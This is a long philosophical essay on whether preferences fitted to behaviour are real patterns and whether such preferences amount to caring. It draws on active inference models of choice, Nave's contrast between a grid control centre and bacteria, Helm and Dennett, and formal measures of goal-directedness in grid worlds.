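A table with one parameter for each of the five trial types is an obvious candidate. With 60 trials, each parameter takes about three bits to encode, so a two-parameter description would be nine bits shorter per person than the table if both fitted equally well.

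An even shorter rival is the rule "go to the cloud if its bar shows more than EC points, and otherwise go to the sun". It maps what is on the screen to a movement without reference to the movement's consequences. The rule needs the same two parameters as the preference model, plus a clause for trials with two suns, so in this task the preference has hardly any advantage over the best rival.

Changing what the movements lead to would distinguish the preference model from the threshold rule. If the experimenter reversed the runway, so that moving towards the cloud made the sun's outcome more likely, and told the participants, a person with a preference would switch direction. If she made 40 such choices and the preference model still gave each a probability of 0.8, it would need 13 bits to encode them. The threshold rule would predict the old direction, give each choice a probability of 0.2,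 and need 93 bits. Someone could repair the rule by adding "unless the runway is reversed", but every further change would need another exception, whereas the same preference would cover them all, as Bennett's unity condition requires.

The Tulsa studies didn't include such a reversal, and they didn't fit a reinforcement-learning model to their data. Such a model would have had little to explain, because the participants already knew the odds. Tasks in which people must learn the odds allow a better comparison.

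*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 people made 120 trips to collect apples. One path always yielded six apples. The other yielded between none and twelve, averaging 9.6 in good conditions and 2.4 in bad ones. For one apple, a ranger would reveal the conditions. Anyone who asked and then took the better path would average 6.8 apples a trip, compared with 6 without asking.

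Zhang and colleagues compared their active inference model with two reinforcement-learning models, using a score that penalises parameters in the same way as in the invented example. Active inference scored best, despite having five parameters where the others had two and three. The simpler reinforcement-learning model was a model-free learner, which stores a value for each action without representing what the action leads to. It is the only real alternative here to ascribing a preference. Using the other, model-based learner also ascribes a preference, because that model learns what its actions lead to and ranks the results.

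But the model-free learner was basic. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), an experiment with mice, simple reinforcement learning performed worse than both Bayesian models and reinforcement learning models with additions such as forgetting. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss tasks* (2025) reports that a Bayesian learner outperformed three simpler models in three of four blocks of trials. In the fourth, the best model gave each response a fixed probability.

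Active inference models do not fit every set of choices. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* (2026) reports a test of such models on artificial choices generated by simple reinforcement learners, and none of the models fitted well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some set of prior beliefs can always make behaviour look rational, but a modeller who fixes the form of those beliefs in advance can still fail to fit the behaviour.

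### A desire or a prediction?

Smith and colleagues describe the preferences in their model as "technically" a fixed set of prior expectations about observations. On that description, a person with a high EC expects not to see unpleasant pictures. Klein's objection in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) applies here, since the person could revise the expectation instead of acting on it. The psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press (2020) have a related worry that describing the mind entirely in terms of predictions obscures the difference between believing something and wanting it.

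The fitted model gives some support to this worry. For a person with an EC of 3, the softmax assigns a probability of 62% to an unpleasant picture with six points in every trial, even when the screen shows that six points are not available. This would be absurd as a forecast, and sixty trials of contrary evidence never change it. The model's real forecasts are the likelihoods that link each position to its outcomes, and those are correct. The model therefore separates the probabilities that track the odds from those that determine which odds are worth having, which is the ordinary division between belief and desire.

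Clark, who treats desires as webs of prior beliefs, would not be troubled by this, since he could say that some of those beliefs are too entrenched for an afternoon's evidence to change. Smith and colleagues, in their paper on folk psychology, distinguish the mathematical description from the psychological one. In active inference models of motor control, a prediction about where an arm will be need not correspond to anything a person wants. In models of decisions, the preference distribution identifies what the person wants, even though it is called a prior belief in the mathematics.

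This second answer is more convincing because it is based on what the distribution does in the model. It also gives Klein part of what he asked for. The fitted preference causes action only because the modellers hold it fixed, as they did with the governor, so they have represented a desire without explaining why anyone has it.

If Clark's claim is more than a choice of words, changing what people expect should sometimes change what they want. Participants who had already sat through the unpleasant pictures might have come to expect them and so mind them less. But Mehta and colleagues found no change in average EC at the one-year follow-up, though decision uncertainty fell. This is only weak evidence against Clark because a single session is so little exposure. A series of sessions close together would be a better test.

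For a pattern realist, the fitted quantity saves the same number of bits even if it is called a prediction. It counts as a preference because it ranks outcomes and combines with separate beliefs about what each action will lead to.

### What new choices would show

Mehta and colleagues report that the model matched 81% of choices at the second visit, but they had re-estimated each person's parameters from those same choices. A stricter test would use the parameters from the first visit to predict choices at the second. The correlations of 0.52 and 0.70 for EC suggest that this would work moderately well for most people and badly for some.

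The model was also checked against data it had not used. People with higher decision uncertainty took longer to respond and said they found it harder to decide. People with higher EC reported more anxiety about the unpleasant pictures, with a correlation of 0.34. Within a single person's session, responses also tended to be slower on trials where the model gave a less certain prediction of the choice, but this relation was weak.

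The two parameters also helped a classifier distinguish people who had only depression or anxiety from people who had only a substance use disorder. With the parameters, age and sex, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both groups, was 71% for people it had not been trained on. With age and sex alone, it was 47%, no better than chance.

These results are good evidence that EC describes a regularity in people that extends beyond sixty movements on a runway. Mild realism requires a little more evidence, since a threshold rule with the same number would also correlate with anxiety and diagnosis. If the same EC still predicted choices after the experimenter changed the odds, the layout and the means of responding, the threshold rule, unlike the preference, would need a growing list of exceptions. It would then be reasonable to call the preference real, even though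 another model might explain the same behaviour with a different combination of beliefs and desires.

Passing that test would not show that the brain calculates expected free energy. In the runway task, expected free energy reduces to the average value of the outcomes, so an ordinary expected-utility model with the same softmax assigns each choice the same probability as the active inference model does. No amount of choice data from this task could distinguish the two models. *Prediction in action*, a review of the experimental evidence on active inference, reports a common complaint that the framework yields few distinctive predictions, and it yields none about choices in this task. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (2023) estimates a similar trade-off between reward and punishment without using active inference.

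Brain recordings could provide evidence that choices cannot. Zhang and colleagues recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps while they chose paths, and estimated where in the brain it came from. When participants chose between the two paths, activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, part of the frontal cortex, varied with expected free energy. But it also varied with expected reward alone, and with the value of learning more about the paths. A brain that weighed reward and information differently from expected free energy could produce all three correlations.

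## A power-grid control centre and a bacterium: is a real preference enough for caring?

People who steer away from an unpleasant picture presumably mind seeing it, but the exchange rate fitted to their choices doesn't establish that. Whether a real preference is enough for caring is easier to judge in a system that pursues a complicated goal very reliably but that hardly anyone would suspect of caring about it.

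In *Every body's gotta eat*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) compares the control centre of Britain's electricity grid with the bacteria on her keyboard. She argues that only the bacteria have anything at stake in what they do.

### A blackout and a starving cell

The control centre occupies a large basement outside Reading. It is partly automated, and it monitors millions of sensors to keep the grid at 400 kilovolts. When supply exceeds demand, it lowers the price of electricity. When demand rises, it calls on reserves such as the Dinorwig power station in Snowdonia, which runs water down a mountain to generate power. Wind and sunshine are unreliable, so the centre also uses AI systems to forecast shortages and acts before they happen. (Strictly speaking, matching supply to demand keeps the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and controlling the voltage is a related job, but nothing in the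 comparison depends on this.)

The control centre runs on the electricity it regulates. If it fails badly enough to cause a blackout, it will stop working once its backup generators run out. To that extent, it depends on its own success, as a living thing does.

Nave thinks the likeness ends there, because the control centre depends on its own activity only to keep running, while the bacterium also depends on it to exist. The centre's wires and transistors don't fall apart in a blackout, and when the power returns it carries on as before. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane decay all the time and its metabolism keeps replacing them, so if it starves for long enough, there is nothing left to restart.

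Nave calls her approach bioenactivism, and it belongs to a tradition that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The tradition treats perception and thought as parts of a living thing's activity. Many people in it define a living system as a loop of precarious processes, each of which would stop without the others. Nave finds this too broad because the water cycle also fits the definition, since evaporation feeds the clouds and rain refills the sea, yet few people now think the weather has purposes.

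She prefers constraint closure, an account developed by the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy without being used up by it, as a pipe channels water or an enzyme speeds up a reaction. Constraints are closed when the flows they channel rebuild them. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes close enough to work together, and the enzymes drive the reactions that make new membrane and new enzymes. The control centre also has many constraints, but factories made them and technicians replace them.

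Nave keeps this idea in her later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Brain Inspired's podcast interview with her, *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, opens with a sentence from the book's introduction, according to which the structures that channel an organism's energy also depend on that energy. Brain Inspired also traces forms of the idea to Robert Rosen, Stuart Kauffman, Alicia Juarrero and Terrence Deacon.

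A small equation shows the difference between the two systems. Let $C$ be the amount of an enzyme that helps to make more of itself, $f$ the supply of food, $r$ the rate of production per unit of food, and $d$ the rate of decay:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = (rf - d)\,C$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.1 per hour and the food runs out. A cell that starts with 1,000 copies of the enzyme has about 90 after a day and, on average, fewer than one after three days. Once the last copy is gone, new food doesn't help, because the cell has nothing left to use it with. The control centre's transistors hardly change over those three days, with or without power.

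Nave would distrust this equation. She argues that organisms keep changing what they can do, so no fixed set of equations could describe an organism permanently. If she is right, no fixed preference distribution could either. A pattern realist can accept this, because a preference only has to compress a particular record, and the next record may need a different preference.

The contrast between the two systems is also less absolute than it looks. Laboratories can revive bacteria after years in a freezer, because the cold almost stops their decay. So whether a bacterium must metabolise to stay intact depends partly on the temperature.

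### Between instrumentalism and animism

Nave objects that the free-energy principle reduces staying alive to staying stable. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had made the same reduction half a century earlier. He held that a pendulum coming to rest performs an act of selection, and that it differs only in complexity from an organism learning to cope with a new environment.

Nave argues that if a goal is just the state to which a system returns, goals are "either everywhere, or nowhere at all". Taking such goals literally means attributing purposes to pendulums, which she calls "mathematically-motivated animism". The alternative is instrumentalism, on which a machine's goals exist only relative to somebody's purposes. Nave thinks this account can't be complete, because it requires somebody to have purposes of their own.

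Pattern realism does offer a third option for preferences, between literal wanting and useful fiction. The ball in the bowl fails its test, so not everything has real preferences, and a preference that passes is more than a convenient description.

This position has critics on both sides. Dennett noted that some philosophers rejected his comparison of beliefs with centres of gravity because centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and others because they are obviously real. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to satisfy realist intuitions about the mind. Requiring an advantage over the best rival makes it more definite, but still not strong enough for Nave, who wants to know whose goal it is.

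The line also falls in a different place under pattern realism. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a roughly random new direction. It keeps running if the concentration of an attractive chemical is higher than it was a moment ago. That one rule covers nearly everything it does to find food. A description in terms of ranked outcomes and predicted results of running and tumbling would be longer and would predict no more.

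The case for a preference is stronger for the control centre than for the bacterium. A controller that forecasts demand, works out what each response would do and picks the best one has the structure that a description using preferences requires. If engineers replaced Dinorwig with a field of batteries, an observer who knew the centre's aim and what batteries do could predict the new behaviour. If the centre only called on its reserves in a fixed order, a short rule would predict its behaviour just as well, so the case depends on how much the centre really plans. A pattern realist may therefore credit the control centre with a preference and deny one to the bacterium, which is the reverse of Nave's verdict.

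In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) admits that calling his view "mild realism" was at least a tactical mistake, and says he would rather not commit himself to any such label. Whatever we call his view, we can use it to answer Nave's question about which systems have preferences, but it leaves open what matters to them.

### Swimming towards a useless sugar

On Nave's account, a bacterium's need for food gives its behaviour a purpose. But what a bacterium swims towards can differ from what it needs. The classic evidence is the biochemist Julius Adler's paper *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), parts of which appear in Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*.

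Adler wanted to know whether *E. coli* detects attractive chemicals directly or detects the energy it gets from them. He pushed a thin tube of each chemical into a drop of swimming bacteria, waited an hour, and counted the bacteria that had gone in. Glucose attracted about 187,000 and galactose about 125,000. Glycerol attracted none beyond the background level, although the bacteria grew faster on it than on galactose, doubling every 1.8 hours instead of every 2.6.

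Adler also tested two mutant strains that could not use galactose. One had a fault in each of the three genes for the enzymes that break it down, and the other lacked those genes. Both swam strongly towards galactose. Other mutants ignored a chemical that they could still metabolise normally. Adler concluded that a bacterium doesn't have to metabolise a chemical extensively to be attracted to it, and that metabolising it isn't enough to cause attraction.

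Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews evidence that metabolism often steers bacteria. *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, ignores substitutes it can't metabolise, and stops approaching a chemical if experimenters block its ability to use it. Even in *E. coli*, attraction to oxygen, proline and succinate seems to depend on metabolism, and one group saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol at concentrations like those Adler used. The glycerol result is therefore in dispute, but none of this evidence affects the result from the galactose mutants.

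An observer who recorded only how the bacteria moved would describe the mutants and the ordinary strain in much the same way. So if either had a real preference for galactose, both would. Yet only the ordinary strain gets any benefit from galactose, which it uses as food.

A defender of Nave could say that the mutants are making a mistake, like the animals in Jonathan Bennett's example that snap at bark. *E. coli* presumably has a galactose receptor because galactose fed its ancestors. That is a fair explanation, but it ties the preference to the history of the species, whereas constraint closure concerns how this particular cell keeps itself going now. Bacteria might still care, since people care about plenty of things that do them no good, but the mutants show that a system's needs alone can't determine what it is after.

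Egbert and colleagues also simulated a cell that pursues only what it needs. It has no separate sensors, but its metabolism makes a catalyst that speeds up its own production, and the more catalyst there is, the more often the cell tumbles. It therefore stays where it is feeding well and moves on when it isn't. A sugar it couldn't use would not keep it in place. But the rule "tumble in proportion to the catalyst" describes the cell's behaviour completely, so attributing a preference to it would add nothing to the description.

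| System | Does its activity rebuild its parts? | Does what it pursues sustain it? | Does a preference shorten the best description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control centre | No | It keeps the power on | Probably, if it plans |
| Ordinary *E. coli*, galactose | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| *E. coli* that cannot use galactose | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Simulated cell | Yes, in the model | Yes | No |

### The argument from pattern to caring

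These cases suggest a general argument that a real preference is not enough for caring:

1. A preference is real if it shortens the best description of a record of behaviour.
2. Whether it does so depends only on the record, the way an interpreter reads it, and the code.
3. So if two systems have the same record, and an interpreter reads it the same way, their preferences are equally real.
4. The outcome can matter to one of two such systems and not to the other.
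5. So a system can have a real preference for an outcome that doesn't matter to it.

The argument can't skip most of these steps, and it needs an actual case for step 4. The reality of a pattern concerns how someone can describe behaviour, while caring concerns what matters to the system, but this difference alone doesn't show that the first can't guarantee the second. Talk of a gas's temperature and talk of the average energy of its molecules also seem to be about different things, yet the energy determines the temperature.

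Suppose a woman has bet her savings on a game of chess, and a program faces the same positions and makes the same moves. Attributing a preference for winning shortens the record of her moves and the record of the program's moves by the same number of bits. Winning clearly matters to her. Few people think it matters to the program, and making the program's preference more precise wouldn't convince the rest.

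Dennett would probably reply that the record leaves out too much of the woman's behaviour. Besides moving the pieces, she sleeps badly before the game, sweats during it, and begs for a rematch if she loses. He would add that human caring has no deeper basis than such facts. His slogan in 1993 was that "once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything", and by "everything that happens" he meant events in the brain as well. He mocked the alternative by inventing the zagnet, which behaves exactly like a magnet and is physically indistinguishable from one, but isn't really a magnet.

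This reply works against anyone who thinks that caring is something hidden, beyond everything that happens. But the argument doesn't depend on that view, because the woman and the program differ in many observable ways that the list of moves leaves out. Dennett can therefore accept that a real preference in a narrow record doesn't guarantee caring and still hold that caring is some larger pattern in a fuller record, though he would then have to say which pattern.

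### Caring as a larger pattern

The philosopher Bennett Helm gives an answer that should appeal to a pattern realist. In *Emotions and Motivation*, he agrees that a chess computer has goals and pursues them rationally, but denies that it has desires, because its goals are not worth pursuing to it. On his view, caring about something means having a pattern of emotions and desires that focus on it.

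His example is a father who cares about having a clean house. When his children track in mud, he is angry with them. He worries about whether he can clean up before the dinner guests arrive, and is relieved if he does and embarrassed if he doesn't. He thinks about buying a doormat. Each emotion has its own object, such as the children or the guests, but they all make sense because of the clean house in the background. If he never noticed dirt, or noticed and felt nothing, it would be hard to believe that he cared.

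Helm says that such a pattern is projectible, meaning that it carries over to new situations. To compare it with a list of reactions, suppose forty kinds of event could affect the house, and the father might or might not feel each of five emotions about each kind. Listing his reactions takes 200 bits. Someone who already knows how emotions such as relief and worry work needs to learn only that he cares about the house. Picking the house out from a thousand things that people care about takes ten bits, plus some extra bits for the occasions when he doesn't react as expected. The general knowledge takes many bits to state, but it also applies to everything else he cares about and to other people.

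For Helm, however, the pattern is rational as well as statistical. Someone who fears for the house *ought* to be relieved when the danger passes, and failing to feel relief is a kind of mistake. Counting bits can't show that anyone ought to feel anything, but it can show that we predict a person better by assuming he mostly feels what someone who cared would have reason to feel than by using any rule that leaves out reasons. The intentional stance has always relied on an assumption of rationality in this way.

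The account looks circular. Emotions are warranted only if their focus really matters to the person, and mattering to the person consists in being the focus of those same emotions. Helm replies that neither comes first, because each makes sense only together with the other. That is acceptable up to a point, since many concepts come in groups, and nobody can explain "buying" without "selling". But defining the two together doesn't help much in deciding whether a given system has them or only imitates them.

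The control centre already meets two of Helm's requirements for caring, since it constantly monitors threats to the voltage and is ready to act on them. Engineers could add states that work somewhat like emotions. One would make the centre check its sensors more often while a shortage threatened, another would return it to normal once the danger passed, and a third would make it abandon a plan that kept failing. All three would focus on keeping the voltage at 400 kilovolts, and together they would carry over to new threats. If this is enough for caring, a few more lines of code could make the centre care. If it isn't, that must be because these states are not real emotions, which Helm defines as *feelings* that something matters.

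Helm can at least explain why caring is not the same as strength of will. In *Freedom of the Heart*, he describes an executive who decides that he should care more about his wife and children. The executive makes himself spend time with them and finds it a chore. His will is firm and his behaviour has changed, but he doesn't care yet, and his feelings will follow later only if he is lucky. If we fitted a preference to how he spends his weekends, we might still find a strong one for family life.

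### Something to lose

For Nave, precariousness separates the bacterium from every version of the control centre. Adding emotion-like states to the centre would make no difference, because its parts would still survive a blackout.

Unlike description length, precariousness identifies an outcome that is bad for the system whatever anyone else thinks of it, namely falling apart. On its own, though, this gives only an all-or-nothing standard. Nave therefore adopts the idea of adaptivity from Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the designers of the simulated cell. An adaptive system regulates its interactions with the world to move towards conditions that support it and away from those that threaten it, before the threat becomes fatal. Things can then go better or worse for it by degrees.

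But something can be bad for a system without mattering to it, as drought is for grass. Nave grants that the bacterium probably doesn't care whether it survives, because it can't flexibly consider alternatives or model itself. It only has something that it could, in principle, learn to care about. So even on her account, precariousness is at most a starting point for caring, and most of what caring requires still has to be added.

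Caring may not even have to start with survival. If a control centre had Helm's full range of emotions, felt as vividly as a person feels them, and parts that never wore out, it could dread a blackout without any danger to its own existence. Nave would say that no such control centre could come about, because feelings and purposes grow out of staying alive. That is plausible as an account of how caring arose, and she suggests that evolution, learning and society could lead from survival to catching baseballs and dancing tangoes. But it doesn't follow that caring about a tango *consists* in anything to do with survival. Helm makes a related point against theories that tie emotion to the smooth running of the body. What a person finds worthwhile, such as a clean house, need not be something that biology can specify.

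### Parts that care

Dennett moved closer to Nave's view late in his career. In the 1970s he proposed explaining the mind by dividing it into a committee of simpler agents, then dividing those in turn, until the last ones were so stupid that a machine could replace them. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he says he still thinks this is basically right, but that he was wrong to imagine the parts as orderly clerks.

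He pointed out that a computer keeps its parts' needs separate from their performance. Every circuit gets its power whether or not it does anything useful, and programs wait in a queue for their turn. He suspected that this is why people feel a computer could never care about anything. The computer "doesn't have to care" because nothing inside it runs a risk, not because it is made of silicon. Neurons, by contrast, compete for energy and raw materials, and he had come to think that this competition underlies the push and pull of emotions. He didn't think neurons were conscious, because then, he said, athlete's foot would be conscious too.

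*Dennett Recants* (2017), a blog post about Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, credits Dennett's change of view to Terrence Deacon and others. It argues that the change has larger implications than Dennett realised, because computation alone might not be enough for a mind. Dennett did not go that far, and in his talk *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* he still argues that the brain is a computer, though one very different from a laptop.

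The abstract *Desire homuncularism* develops the idea into a theory in which complex desires must consist of simpler ones. At the bottom are Deacon's patterns of constraint. In the simplest case, two processes that would each soon burn themselves out interfere with each other in a way that makes both last longer. On this theory, a mind is like a volunteer club rather than a business corporation. A corporation keeps pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but a club's aims shift when it gains or loses members, because those aims are a compromise between what the members want.

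The theory also explains why a goal made of many wants should be tied more closely to the actual state of the world. Someone could make a corporation's goal appear satisfied by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to do the same with a club's goal, they would have to fool each member. This extends Dennett's point about adding connections to a thermostat.

The control centre is a useful test because some of the people who work there presumably worry about blackouts. But replacing an engineer doesn't change the centre's target of 400 kilovolts, so by this standard the centre is a corporation rather than a club, and its staff's caring doesn't become its own. That seems right. Unfortunately, the brain doesn't look much like a club either. People lose neurons throughout their lives and usually go on caring about the same things. Serious brain damage can change what someone cares about, but a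 major reorganisation can also change what a company pursues, so this doesn't set the brain apart from a corporation.

The theory also has a problem at the bottom of the hierarchy. If every caring thing needed caring parts, the hierarchy would never end. The theory avoids this by stopping at Deacon's constraints, which maintain themselves but presumably don't care in any ordinary sense. Caring must then arise somewhere from parts that don't care. A theory that allows this at one level needs a reason to forbid it at a higher one, and the examples of the club and the corporation don't provide one. They do show that a goal can belong to a system more or less deeply, which a count of bits might not capture.

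### Holding to a standard

John Haugeland thought the difference lay in commitment. In 1979 he complained that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. In "Pattern and Being", his essay on Dennett's real patterns, he argued that recognising a pattern involves more than responding to it. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes chess as his model case, where knowing the game's standards lets a player recognise what is on the board. A player who sees a rook jump over a pawn has to decide whether she misread the board, her opponent cheated, or they are no longer playing chess; she can't just note it down as an unusual move.

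Dennett answered in 1993 that by "recognition" he meant only telling things apart and responding differently to them. Any sequence that isn't random has a pattern that some possible observer could pick out, even if that observer had to be the size of the universe. This succeeds as a defence of real patterns. The grid controller's preference can shorten the record of what it does even if nobody, including the controller, insists on any standard.

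Haugeland's richer notion is a more promising account of caring. The control centre can reject a faulty sensor reading that conflicts with a hundred others, which looks a little like insisting on a standard. But if engineers removed the check, the centre would accept the bad reading and carry on. The chess player would object if told to let rooks jump, because she wants the game to be chess.

Commitment to a standard can't explain what caring is, because it already seems to be a way of caring about that standard. The proposal is also too demanding, since a dog can be frantic when its owner leaves without holding itself or anything else to a standard. Helm allows for such creatures, which he calls emotional wantons. They care about things in the world but, unlike the executive when he decides to change, don't concern themselves with what they care about.

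### Whether it has to feel like anything

The most natural explanation for why the chess player cares and the program doesn't is that losing would feel terrible to her. This would also explain why the control centre's imitation of relief is unconvincing.

Feeling has to mean more than a signal that rewards or punishes, since engineers could easily add a signal like that to the control centre. Helm criticises the philosopher Jesse Prinz for treating the good or bad side of an emotion as a kind of inner command for more or less of the same. Such a signal makes a response more or less likely, but it doesn't make the response worth giving.

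Some evidence suggests that emotion matters in practical life. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their scores on standard intelligence tests tend to stay the same, but their personalities often change dramatically, which he attributes to losing the emotional responses that guide practical reasoning. This supports Helm's view that emotions are not optional, but it can't show that the *feeling* is what matters, because the patients also lose the bodily and behavioural side of emotion.

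Requiring felt affect fits most people's judgements about these cases better than the other proposals do, and it doesn't depend on whether a system's parts decay. But there is no agreed way to find out which systems have felt affect. We can't tell from the number of bits a preference saves or from a test for constraint closure. Dennett would also object if the requirement meant something that no possible observation could bear on, since that would bring back the zagnet.

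Some philosophers deny that feeling is necessary for a being to count morally. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. In another paper, Mogensen argues that if it is good for a being to get what it desires, then some beings with no capacity for consciousness can be better or worse off. Which beings these are depends on what counts as a desire. If any real preference counted, a steady 400 kilovolts might be good for the control centre. Mogensen looks to more developed theories of desire to avoid such counter-intuitive results.

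## A mouse in a grid world: measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

The case for saying the control centre has a preference rested on a guess that mentioning its goal would shorten a description of what it does. Nobody seems to have measured this for a power grid, but researchers have measured something similar for simulated creatures in small grid worlds. The usual example is a mouse that may or may not be trying to reach some cheese. An observer sees the grid and the mouse's moves, and wants to measure how well the goal of reaching the cheese explains those moves.

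The mouse is only a few lines of code, so hardly anyone would say that the cheese matters to it, but it could still have a real preference for cheese.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names something the system is trying to achieve and derives the outputs from that.

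They begin with three informal examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as long as the goal description, "keep the room near the set temperature". The third example is the network that picks moves in the go program AlphaGo. This network plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. So on this approach a system can have a goal without planning.

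To get a number, Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal probability at the start and then apply Bayes' rule. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed moves, and $M_d$ the probability that the device descriptions give to them. Then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Both $M_g$ and $M_d$ are weighted averages over many descriptions. In the ideal version, a description that takes $\ell$ bits to state gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a long, contrived goal adds almost nothing to the average. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* challenges this kind of test with the theorem that every system admits a goal, and the weighting partly answers that challenge. The logarithm of $M_g/M_d$ is nearly the same as the advantage over the best rival, but it averages over the descriptions on each side, while the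 advantage compares the shortest ones.

A flaw in the ideal version is that the agent description can never lead by more than the length of a general-purpose planner, however long the record. This is because a device can be a program that contains such a planner, and giving that program the goal turns any agent description into a device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for running time as well as length. Since agents would have no such penalty for planning, this could make everything look like an agent, so they also suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. A simpler answer is to count the program with the planner as a preference description, because it ranks outcomes and works out what each action would lead to.

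Their experiments use a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 situations and about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ possible tables of responses. Stating a whole table takes 48 bits, while stating a goal takes two. But a device description only has to specify responses for the situations that come up. For ten moves up an empty corridor, it needs 5.7 nats, compared with 13.9 for random guessing.

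| What the triangle did | Nats, as a device | Nats, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by odds of about 940 to 1. The roundabout route also favours it, even though the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. For the triangle that changed its target, Orseau and colleagues used a version in which an agent can switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent description takes 92.1 nats and does worse than the alternative.

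The random walk shows why a comparison with a plain list of moves is still necessary. Listing 100 moves takes 138.6 nats, less than either description, so neither captures a pattern. Even so, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it has no option for "neither".

The device descriptions compared with the agent description in these experiments are also rather weak. A device reacts to one cell at a time, while the agent description uses the whole map with no penalty. The agent description leads by only about ten bits on the magenta run, and a device that could recognise a particular junction might do better.

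### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

A clumsy mouse may still be after the cheese, so the observer needs a prediction for every level of skill. For each average level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. In a grid world, the result is a softmax with a rationality parameter $\beta$, which does the same job as policy precision. If there are $n$ possible moves, the score is

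$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual behaviour, $U$ is the utility function that represents the goal, and $\pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t)$ is the predicted probability of move $d_t$ in situation $s_t$.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which gives a predicted probability of $2/(2+\tfrac{1}{2})$, or 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options.

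The scores add up over longer runs. Suppose a mouse has four possible moves at each step, and the goal model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the move the mouse makes. The gain over guessing is $\ln(0.7/0.25) = \ln 2.8$, or about 1.03 nats per move. Over twenty moves, that comes to about 20.6 nats, or nearly 30 bits.

Doubling every utility halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the score unchanged. MEG therefore doesn't need to separate a strong preference from high policy precision, because it measures only how well the two together predict behaviour. A high score doesn't mean that the mouse wants the cheese badly, or even that it wants the cheese at all. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69.

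The more serious limitation is that MEG compares the goal only with guessing. A thermostat that always responds correctly to the temperature gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats per decision, although a two-bit list describes everything it does. The mouse in the example has the same problem, because the rule "go to the side where the cheese is" predicts its choices just as well without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with mechanical alternatives, so their method comes closer to what a pattern realist needs. A high MEG score shows that the behaviour has some regularity, but describing that regularity may not require a preference.

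### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues against this whole project, and MEG in particular. Three of its objections use variations of the mouse example.

If the grid contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so Rajcic and Søgaard say that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

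MacDermott and colleagues had already proved the opposite, that a system's MEG for a utility function is zero if its decisions cannot affect that function. All behaviours then achieve the same expected utility, and the most random of them is choosing uniformly among the moves. Assuming the system has that goal therefore gives the same predictions as guessing at random.

In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it doesn't undermine the measure, because they are all goal-directed to degree zero. MacDermott and colleagues say the score measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants any.

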